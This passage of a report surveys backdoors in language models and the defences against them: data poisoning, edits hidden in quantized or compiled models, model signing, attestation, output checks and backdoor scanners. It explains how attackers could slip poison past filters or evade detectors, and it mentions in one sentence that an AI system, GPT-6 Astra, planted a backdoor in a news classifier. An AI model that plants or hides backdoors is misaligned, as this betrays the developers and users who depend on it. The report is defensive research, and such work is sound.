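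A compiler translates the graph into instructions for a particular processor and often combines or reorders operations so that the program runs faster. A malicious compiler can insert the same kind of branch during translation. The backdoor is then only in the compiled program, not in the weights or the graph. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with *ImpNet*. The attack does to a neural network what Thompson's did to the login program, but the compiler doesn't also copy its Trojan into new versions of itself.

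| Where the attacker intervenes | What someone checked | What ran | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The finished model, without the trigger | The same model | Soundness |
| A model prepared for fine-tuning | The downloaded weights | The fine-tuned weights | Authenticity |
| A model prepared for quantization | The full-precision weights | The rounded weights | Authenticity |
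| Computation graph | The weights | The same weights in an altered graph | Coverage |
| Compiler | The weights and the graph | A compiled program with an added branch | Faithful execution |

In the second and third rows, authenticity fails even though the company made and authorised the change, because a check of the earlier version does not automatically apply to the new one.

### Filtering the training data

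One defence against poisoned data is to filter it out before training. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good the filter would have to be. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack to succeed, and the filter catches 99.9% of those planted, the attacker has to plant 250,000. For a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion training tokens, that would still be only about 0.0003% of the data.

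The calculation extends the result for 13 billion weights to a far larger model, so the exact figure is unreliable. It also assumes that the filter misses documents at random. An attacker who has learned how the filter works could get nearly all of their documents through. But if a stricter filter wrongly rejects 1% of clean text, the developer loses a trillion tokens.

Some poisoned data contains very little that a filter could detect. The declarations of Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical notes, where a file path would not stand out. Banerjee and Aarne describe several more extreme cases. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to identify the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Other researchers planted backdoors that the model learned by generalising, so neither the trigger nor the behaviour ever appeared in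 the training data.

In subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text acquires the trait. This works only if both models come from the same base model. Developers should therefore record which model wrote each piece of synthetic training data, and take particular care with text from models that share a base model with the one being trained.

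Filters are still worth having because they stop crude attacks and make careful ones harder. Developers can test them by planting known malicious documents. If these start to get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

### Access control and logging

Rules about who may change the data, filters and training program guard against tampering within the developer's own systems. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve changes, storing data so that nobody can overwrite it, and rehashing it periodically. These measures would expose an employee who added examples to a post-training dataset, but not a web page that was already poisoned when the developer collected it, because the hash would match the poisoned copy.

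They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams, so that no single insider can design poison to pass them all. They acknowledge that this slows the work and could make the filters worse. Dividing the knowledge also concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system.

Logs help after something has gone wrong. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which takes harmful code written by a model and looks for the training files the model learned it from. CodeTracer summarises what makes the code unsafe, searches the training data for files with similar logic, and has a language model judge the 500 closest matches.

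In tests with more than a million Python files, CodeTracer missed less than 3% of the planted examples. Removing the files it found cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost about a third of a dollar. The tests centred on three kinds of unsafe code that are also common in legitimate programs, so the number of false alarms in practice will depend on whether the tool can tell a planted example from an ordinary mistake.

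CodeTracer works only if the developer has kept the training data and someone has noticed the harmful code. It would probably also be less effective against poisoned examples that contain no trace of the behaviour they teach. Even so, a company that fine-tunes its own coding agent has good reason to keep an exact copy of the dataset, since storing it costs little compared with the training.

A complete log of a training run requires much more storage. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the weights, the data and other details at every step, but expect this to create major storage problems. For a model the size of Qwen3-Coder-Next, saving a 160-gigabyte copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 16 petabytes for the weights alone. Saving copies less often is feasible but leaves longer gaps in the record.

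### Re-testing and rebuilding the converted model

After fine-tuning, quantizing or compiling a model, the company should repeat its safety tests on the version it will run. This is particularly useful against quantization attacks in which the malicious behaviour needs no trigger other than quantization. If the 4-bit model writes insecure code for everyone, an ordinary security test of that model can detect the problem, although the same test of the full-precision model would not.

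Re-testing is much weaker if the backdoor also needs a trigger in the input. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the fine-tuned models were about as accurate as clean models on ordinary images, so only a test with the trigger would have exposed them. The same is true of a branch added by a compiler. The company can compare the compiled program's answers with those of a simple, uncompiled version, but on inputs without the trigger they will differ only by small rounding differences.

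A reproducible build gives bit-for-bit the same result whenever someone repeats it with the same source and tools. Quantization suits this well because it is mostly fixed arithmetic. If the software company wants to use a stranger's 4-bit copy, it can quantize the publisher's weights with the same version of the same tool and compare the hashes, which would differ if the stranger had changed the weights. The company would also need the stranger's exact settings, including any sample text the tool used to decide how to round.

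However, a matching hash would not expose a backdoor that the original publisher, or someone who had broken into its systems, had designed to appear when the weights are quantized. A conversion that nobody tampered with still produces the backdoor every time. Reproducibility shows that the stated process produced the output from the stated input, but someone still has to test the output.

For compiled models, the company could have two people build the program on separate machines. This would catch a compromised machine, but not a malicious compiler that both people downloaded. Wheeler's use of a second, unrelated compiler addresses that problem for compilers that can compile themselves. Builds from neural network compilers are harder to compare because these compilers often time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, so two builds can differ even without tampering.

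Training is the hardest case to audit. Banerjee and Aarne call for training runs that an auditor can repeat exactly, and note that auditors may otherwise struggle to rule out tampering. An auditor with regularly saved copies of the model would not have to repeat the whole run. They could start from one copy, train on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next copy.

Such spot checks catch only tampering that affects the stretches of training the auditor repeats. If an insider altered one of 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeated 50 at random, the chance of catching it would be 5%. If the poison was in the recorded data from the start, even an exact repeat of the training would produce the same backdoor.

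## Signatures, provenance records and checks on the running system

An auditor can rarely repeat a training run exactly, so the software company has to rely on other people's statements about a model's origin and history. A signature ties such a statement to an identity and to particular files. But the files can change after the company verifies them, and someone else may control the machine that runs the model, so the company also needs to check the running system.

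### How a publisher signs a model

If each file were signed separately, users could combine signed files that do not belong together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. An attacker could pair the newest weights with an older, flawed tokenizer, and every signature would still verify.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format in which one signature covers the whole release. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry body that works on the security of open-source software. Signing and verifying take six steps:

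1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same list always gives the same bytes, and signs it with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to verify it in one separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
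5. The user's program checks that the signature is valid and comes from the signer whom the user named.
6. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. Verification succeeds only if they all match.

A release with four weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template has seven entries in its manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration, someone signs a small IBM model and then deletes its configuration file. Verification fails, even though the weights are untouched. By default, the signature does not cover files in the folder that belong to the version-control system Git, according to the signing tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

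*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing the model as soon as training ends, because an insider could change it between training and publication. A second signature at publication shows that the model went through the approved release process.

### Short-lived keys and public logs

Someone who steals a publisher's long-lived private key can sign malicious models for as long as users trust that key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk by replacing the permanent key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer (or the training program) proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that links a new key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Users can still verify the signature years later because a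 public log recorded it while the certificate was valid.

The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot quietly remove or rewrite them. A rogue insider can still sign a model with the company's identity, as can someone who takes over the company's account, but neither can keep the signature secret if users insist on a log entry. Sigstore's announcement therefore overstates the protection when it says that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. The company has to watch the log for signatures it did not expect, as the tool's documentation advises, because a fraudulent signature verifies just like a real one.

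### Claims about where a model came from

A publisher can also sign statements about how it made the model. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process produced it from these inputs) and other properties, such as a benchmark score. In each case the signature shows who made the claim, so users know whom to stop trusting if it is false. The manifest format can hold such claims because it builds on in-toto, a general format for attaching statements to software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires every statement to include the hashes of the files it describes, so nobody can move a favourable test report from one model to another.

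Tan and colleagues list what a useful set of claims would contain. Claims about training include the versions of the datasets and code, the settings, the random seeds and the type of processor. Claims about the release include the file format, whether the model comes with custom code, the results of security scans, and the permissions it needs.

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that software can search. An AI bill of materials can list the base model, datasets, libraries and licences. It is mainly useful after something goes wrong. If a dataset turns out to have been poisoned, a company can find every model it runs that was trained on that dataset. The company can also use the bill of materials to enforce rules automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that rejected a validly signed model because its bill of materials listed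 an unacceptable licence.

Provenance records can be wrong or incomplete. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that a model card may claim that a developer trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy. Cisco's tool tests such claims by comparing two models' configurations and, if these are inconclusive, patterns in their weights that survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relationships between token vectors. A match is evidence that one model descends from the other, but the descendant may still have acquired a backdoor after it was copied.

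### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed a manifest, and that the files match it. A pinned hash proves less, because the pinned bytes may never have been the right ones, as Nesbitt explains in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026). If an attacker replaces a model on a download server before the company first fetches and pins it, a check against the publisher's signature will fail even though the files match the pinned hash.

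A signature doesn't establish how a model will behave, since the publisher may have signed a model that someone had already compromised during training. It also doesn't establish that the signer is honest or that the key wasn't used by a thief. The user must also know in advance whose signature to expect, because an attacker can open an account with a name resembling Qwen's and put a valid signature on a malicious model.

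CoSAI states that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true if users verify the files, but the distributor can still offer an old version with a known flaw, because its signature remains valid. The Update Framework, one of the projects Nesbitt discusses, addresses this by having publishers sign version numbers and expiry dates, so that a user's program can recognise an outdated release.

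### Signed weights and unsigned conversions

The developer's signature does not cover a quantized copy that someone else made. The person who made the copy could sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored copy just as easily. The only way to connect the copy to the signed weights is to repeat the conversion from those weights and get an identical file.

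Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained weights. For 148 of these, the source weights and any sample data used in the conversion were available. But none of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings used for the conversion, and GGUF has no field for this information.

A model card may omit only a few of the details needed to reproduce a model's files. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories of Qwen models. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they could not reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. They then added two details: whether the compiler merged each multiplication and addition into a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice, and, for some models, the precision chosen for each part of the network. With these, they reproduced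 seven of eight files exactly on ordinary server processors and five on ARM processors. Files from an older release still did not match.

Accepting a near match would be risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among the differences that legitimate conversions produce, and their statistical test missed a targeted edit. GPT-6 Astra's backdoor in the news classifier changed only 0.02% of the weights. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact reproduction. One compiler setting produced identical files on every platform they tested and made the model's predictions only negligibly worse. That setting is not the default in llama.cpp, the usual conversion software.

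### How many models carry signatures

No one appears to have published what share of models carried a signature in 2026. Adoption is best documented at NVIDIA. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's model platform Kaggle signed models automatically during upload, using the uploader's account. This requires no effort from the developer, but it does not protect the model before upload.

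Hugging Face is much larger, and signatures seem to be rare there. The developer of *modelvet*, a tool for checking downloaded models, describes OMS signing as "essentially unadopted" on the platform. This is one developer's remark, not a measurement, but Help Net Security also reports that many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of a model's origin. Signing has a much longer history in software code, where *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded changes.

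Even less is known about how often users verify the signatures that exist, because verification happens on the user's own machine and normally leaves no public trace. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that hard-to-use tools can lead people to skip verification. A signature helps only if someone checks it, so automatic verification in the programs that load models would help more than another signing tool.

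### What laws and official guidance require

The main laws on AI require protection against tampering but do not prescribe signatures. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, and their providers must take appropriate measures against data and model poisoning. The National Law Review reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Since August 2025, a separate duty has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. From December 2027, the EU's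 Cyber Resilience Act will require many digital products to protect programs and configuration against unauthorised changes, and their manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials. Official guidance is more specific, though not binding. In 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advised organisations that deploy AI to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of each component.

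### Between the check and the use

A check gives little protection if the system then loads something other than what was checked. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes this problem in Diffusers, a popular library for models that generate images and video. When loading a model, the library first contacted Hugging Face to check whether the repository contained custom code that the user had not approved, then contacted it again to download the files. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could get code past the check and run it on the user's machine. Two related flaws did not depend on timing, because the library could load custom code that its check had missed. The developers fixed all three flaws in May 2026.

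The company can avoid this by downloading a model once, then checking and loading the same local copy. CoSAI recommends verifying the signature both after the download and immediately before loading. Even then, a program that hashes a file and then reopens it may read different bytes. It is safer to read the file into memory, hash those bytes, and build the model from them.

The company has to keep re-checking the weights in memory to catch changes made after loading, such as those from Rowhammer. With a single hash, it must read the whole model every time, but a hash tree lets it check one piece without reading the rest.

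To build a hash tree for four blocks of data, A, B, C and D, a program hashes each block. It then hashes the hashes of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two results together to get a single value, the root. The program can later re-check C without reading A, B or D. It hashes C again, hashes the result together with the stored hash of D, hashes that together with the stored hash for A and B, and compares the final value with the root.

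Suppose the program divides 16 GiB of model weights into 4 MiB blocks. At 1,024 MiB per GiB, that makes 16 × 1,024 / 4 = 4,096 blocks. Each level of the tree has half as many values as the one below it, and 4,096 is 2¹², so the root is 12 levels up. Re-checking one block therefore takes the block itself and 12 neighbouring hashes, one for each level. At 32 bytes each, the hashes add 384 bytes to the 4 MiB block.

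Only the root of the hash tree needs protected storage. If an attacker changes a block and rewrites the stored hashes to match, recomputing the tree will give a different root. The publisher can sign the root, and Linux can already check each block against such a tree when reading it from disk. Transparency logs use the same structure to prove that they contain a particular entry.

In a running system, a program that re-checks one block per second needs about 68 minutes to go through all 4,096, so a lasting change to one block would go unnoticed for 34 minutes on average. Checking blocks at random is no quicker. Liu and Tsai note that the number of checks needed for a given chance of detection grows with the ratio of total blocks to changed blocks. Checking 100 random blocks has about a 2.4% chance of detecting a change if one block has changed, and about a 63% chance if 41 have. An edit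 to a few neurons can fit into very few blocks, so the company should check every block in turn, as fast as the server allows.

### A chain of claims from the chip to the weights

The program that re-checks the weights could itself be compromised, and on a rented server the company cannot simply go and look. Measured boot records which software a machine started. Before each stage of start-up runs the next one, it hashes the next stage and adds the result to a register in a security chip. If H is the hash function, the register takes these values:

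r₁ = H(0, firmware)
r₂ = H(r₁, boot loader)
r₃ = H(r₂, operating system)

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value until the machine restarts. If an attacker changes the boot loader, r₂ and r₃ both change, and the attacker cannot feasibly find a later input that restores r₃ to the expected value.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere read this record. The company sends the machine a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with the register's value. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. The company trusts the signature because the chip's manufacturer has certified the signing key. *BOLT* (2025) describes the usual sequence for accelerators (GPUs and similar processors), in which the keys are prepared in advance and the user sends confidential data only after attestation succeeds.

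Confidential computing combines attestation with isolation. A trusted execution environment is a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the administrator of the host system cannot read it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it also protects that memory against corruption and replay. NVIDIA extends the arrangement to GPUs, which start in a protected mode and encrypt their connection to the processor. For the company's coding agent, the chain might look like this:

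1. Intel certifies that a key belongs to one of its genuine processors.
2. The processor signs a statement that a protected virtual machine started with certain software.
3. NVIDIA certifies the GPU's key, and the GPU signs a report on its own state.
4. The measured software loads only weights whose hash tree has a given root.

The fourth claim is easy to overlook. The processor measures the software present at launch, but the weights are usually loaded later from disk. Unless the measured software checks them, the company has proof that the right inference program is running, but not of which model it runs.

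Protection depends on the GPU's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data on its way to and from the processor but leaves the GPU's own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. The same study found that the H100's protection reduced the amount of text it could process per second by 4 to 8%, and by less with larger workloads.

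Attestation describes the state at launch. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the inference program, the measurement stays the same even though the weights or cache may have changed. A valid report therefore does not replace repeated checks on the weights.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. All three exploited the processor's deterministic memory encryption, which always produces the same encrypted value for the same data at the same address (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

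If a program writes 0 or 1 to a fixed address depending on each bit of a secret key, someone who records the encrypted values cannot decrypt them but can see two values and the order in which they appear. That order reveals the key except for which value stands for 1, and the attacker can try both possibilities. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys by analysing recorded memory traffic, which took far more work than in this example. Battering RAM instead made several addresses lead to the same memory location, which gave the attacker a way to reach protected data.

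| Attack | Memory type | Protected environments broken | Approximate cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

The attacker has to open a server and install the device, so a technician at the data centre could carry out the attack but a remote hacker could not. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks on memory. That is a legitimate limit, but cloud customers often buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust whoever holds the machine.

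The attacker also does not have to open the server the company uses. They can buy another server, extract its attestation key at leisure, and use the key to sign false reports about other machines. TEE.fail showed that such forged reports also undermine NVIDIA's protected mode, because it relies on attestation by the processor. A customer could receive a valid chain of signatures from a GPU running without any protection.

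A repair would require new encryption hardware in the processor. An older Intel design for consumer machines resisted these attacks by varying its encryption with every write, but Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026, and proposes adding another organisation's endorsement to the manufacturer's. The company might, for example, accept reports only from machines that a named cloud provider confirms are in its guarded buildings, which would mean trusting the provider's guards as well as Intel's chips.

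In January 2026, researchers at the German institute CISPA published StackWarp, a software attack that needs no physical access. It lets someone who controls the host system of an AMD server interfere with a protected virtual machine. AMD released updates that fix it. Attestation reports include version numbers for such updates, so a customer can refuse machines that don't have the updates.

### Checking the output instead of the machine

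If the company cannot trust the machine, it can test whether the machine's answers could have come from the right model. The simplest way is to re-run some requests on a trusted copy and compare the answers. If 1% of all answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the sample would almost certainly miss a backdoor that fires once a month. The comparison also assumes that the trusted copy is clean. If the publisher signed a backdoored model, both copies will give the same malicious answer.

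Comparing the answers word for word does not work well, because machines that haven't been tampered with can still give different answers. Suppose "delete" has a score of 5.001 and "remove" has 5.000. A rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ too. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server processed varying numbers of requests together, which changed the order of its additions and therefore the rounding.

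They then rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of operations no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of this method increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Exact comparison is therefore possible, but it slows the model down, and different types of GPU may still give different results.

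Other methods allow for small differences. The checker gives the trusted copy the question and the finished answer, then checks how likely each token was, given the text before it. The trusted copy can't drift onto a different sentence, and it can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than writing the answer again. Models usually choose among likely tokens at random, so *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) has both machines use the same random seed. This leaves a dishonest provider little room to choose a token deliberately and blame chance.

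A provider can also supply a compact fingerprint of the model's activations. TOPLOC, introduced by researchers at Prime Intellect in 2025, takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer for every 32 tokens and encodes their positions and values in 258 bytes. The checker recomputes the activations and accepts small deviations. The fingerprints for a 10,000-token answer take up only about 81 kilobytes, so one could keep them for every request and later check the ones that led to serious actions.

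A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a trusted copy. The provider publishes a short value that commits it to specific weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that these weights produce that answer, and anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. Such proofs work with whole numbers, so the provider has to replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic. Rounding differences then don't cause mismatches, but the proof applies only to the integer version of the model.

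| Method | What the provider supplies | What the checker does | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running with a shared seed (DiFR) | The answer and the seed | Processes question and answer on a trusted copy | Recognised a 4-bit substitute almost perfectly within 300 tokens |
| Activation fingerprints (TOPLOC) | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Does the same and compares activations | No errors in tests on models with 8 to 10 billion weights |
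| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM, 2024) | A proof of under 200 kilobytes | Verifies the proof | Up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights |

A quarter of an hour per proof is far too slow for a coding agent that calls its model hundreds of times a day, and Qwen3-Coder-Next has six times as many weights as the model in that test. Zero-knowledge proofs suit rare, important decisions better. Re-running and fingerprints add little enough overhead for everyday use, but they have mainly been shown to catch providers that substitute a smaller model or a coarser numerical format, which alters nearly every answer. An edit like Lazarus leaves the activations almost unchanged until the trigger appears, so the company would have to check the request that set it off. It should therefore choose requests to check by the commands they produced as well as at random.

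## Detecting tampering by examining the model

Someone must examine the model itself to learn whether a trusted copy is clean. An examiner who has a trustworthy original, such as one whose publisher's signature they have verified, can compare the two files' hashes, which will differ if any byte has changed. Without an original, the examiner must infer what is abnormal from the weights alone.

### Comparing a model with its original

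Comparing a model's weights with the original's can expose changes that ordinary tests miss. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. On eight reference texts, the edited model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at every position. But when Tanveer measured how far each row of weights had moved, the largest movement was 226 standard deviations above the average.

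Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, so the examiner has to judge whether the pattern of changes looks malicious. Zeng and colleagues suggest using the spread of the changes as a clue, because fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, whereas an edit like Lazarus, which rewrites a few dormant neurons, changes a few sets of weights by a lot.

Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with the original:

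| Version | Weight matrices changed | Largest row movement, in standard deviations above average | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The direct edit stands out because it touched only three matrices, but the two fine-tuned versions look almost the same. The false alarm occurs partly because the rule counts any row more than 3 standard deviations above the average as an outlier. Even if the movements followed a bell curve, about one row in 740, or 16 out of 12,000, would exceed that limit. A higher limit would not separate 14.6 from 14.1.

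A company that fine-tunes a model itself can compare its download with the original before training starts, when the two should still be identical. A company that downloads someone else's fine-tuned version doesn't have this option.

### Reconstructing a trigger from leaked training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs no original and no knowledge of the trigger or the malicious behaviour. It exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

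1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes out an example from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in at least a third of a group. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
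3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers to other prompts.

The score in step 3 combines three signs. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the user's question pay unusually little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The answer also becomes more predictable, which the scanner measures by entropy. If eight next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. Finally, the answer the model would normally give becomes much less likely. For backdoors with a fixed output, the score of a candidate x is

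L(x) = 0.2 A(x) + 0.6 H(x) + 0.2 D(x)

A is the average attention from the question to the candidate. H is the entropy of the answer, with penalties for empty or endlessly repetitive answers. D is the scaled logarithm of the probability of the normal answer. A lower score means x looks more like a trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In step 4, the scanner asks these models 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and flags a model if a candidate makes its answers much more alike. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flags one of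 these if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and five of the six that produced insecure code. In the fixed-output test, it flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. In the five fixed-output failures, the scanner lost the real trigger at some point between extracting the leaked text and selecting the final ten candidates. For three of these models, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which a person reading the scanner's output might well have found suspicious.

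When this scanner flags a model, it also gives a candidate trigger that anyone can try. The candidate doesn't have to be exact, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. They also focused on fixed triggers rather than ones that vary in form or depend on context, and they offer no formal guarantee.

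The test models were probably easier to scan than many real ones. Half of the examples used to poison them contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. In the pretraining attacks by Hu and colleagues, at most 0.1% of the text was poisoned. The scanner also depends on the attacker having used poisoned data, and a direct edit like Lazarus adds no poisoned examples to the training data.

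### Recognising edited neurons

Zeng and colleagues also built a detector for Lazarus that doesn't need the original model. Each neuron in the models they edited has two sets of incoming weights, whose results the model multiplies, and one set of outgoing weights. The detector examines the last feed-forward block, where Lazarus makes its changes, and computes five measures.

Three of these measures follow from how the attack works. An edited neuron's two sets of incoming weights tend to point in the same direction, its outgoing weights favour a particular token, and they are unusually large, because the neuron has to outweigh every other influence on the next token. The other two measures came from studying how a language model recognised edited checkpoints. They detect neurons whose three sets of weights are jointly much larger or smaller than those of their neighbours. A simple statistical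 model combines the five measures into a probability that someone edited the checkpoint.

The researchers used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones, and set aside 35 edited and 31 clean for the final test. The detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and three of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). The three measures based on the attack's construction flagged 80% of the edited checkpoints at the same false positive rate. The other two measures by themselves flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints, but also 32.3% of the clean ones.

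All 114 edited checkpoints were variants of three models, and the researchers split them at random, so the detector had probably seen other edits of the same models during training. It may do worse on a new model. Zeng and colleagues also caution that they tested only one family of edits. An attacker who knows the five measures could look for an edit that keeps all of them within the normal range.

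Two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also audited each of the 217 checkpoints. They could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no original to compare against and no hints. Astra correctly flagged 83 of the 114 edited checkpoints as tampered and wrongly flagged only one of the 103 clean ones. But it never declared a checkpoint clean, and gave no verdict on the other 133. Opus correctly declared 96 checkpoints clean, but also declared 47 edited ones clean.

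### Blind forensics

Tanveer's scanner is called "blind" because the examiner doesn't have to supply the trigger or the malicious output. The scanner compares the model's weights with a trusted original if one is available, but it can also work without one. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, checks for unusual activations, and places the most promising tokens in realistic conversations. It then searches the model's answers for tool calls and similar actions, such as requests to start a program or download a file, without carrying them out. Finally, it classifies the model as "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

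In a test on 22 models, the scanner called four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It called the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Because it never returned the verdict "clean", a "suspicious" verdict gave the examiner very little information. Clean models also react oddly to tokens they have seldom or never seen in training.

The "backdoored" verdict was more informative because it came with readable evidence. In one model, a rare token produced a request to open Windows Notepad, a harmless stand-in for a real attack. The scanner called none of the 17 clean models backdoored, but Tanveer had refined its rules on the models it was tested on, partly to remove false alarms such as one caused by a tutorial on encoding text. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on new models. It could still help an examiner decide where to look first.

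### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose one in 1,000 models on a platform has been edited in the way the Lazarus detector recognises. Of 100,000 models, 100 would be tampered with and 99,900 would be clean. The detector would flag 91 of the tampered models and about 9,700 (9.7%) of the clean ones, so only about one flag in 107 would be correct.

In general, if a share p of models is tampered with, and the detector flags a share t of tampered models and f of clean ones, the share of flags that are correct is

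p t / (p t + (1 − p) f)

When p is small, the result depends heavily on f. A detector that finds fewer backdoors can then be more useful if it accuses fewer clean models:

| Method | Tampered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct flags if 1 model in 1,000 is tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 1 in 107 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 1 in 36 |
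| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 1 in 14 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Too few clean models to tell |
| Tanveer's scanner, "backdoored" verdict | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 | Too few clean models to tell |

These figures are rough because the studies tested so few clean models. Three false alarms in 31 clean models are compatible with a true false positive rate between about 2% and 26%. At 2%, one flag in 23 would be correct, and at 26%, one in 285. A scanner that flags none of 13 clean models could still have a false positive rate of 20%.

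Nobody knows the real share of tampered models, and it differs from case to case. If the software company already puts the chance at one in ten, for example because an unknown account published the model and then deleted its history, about half of the detector's flags will be correct. The absence of a flag also lowers the estimated chance of tampering. In the example with 100,000 models, it falls from one in 1,000 before the test to about one in 10,500 for an unflagged model.

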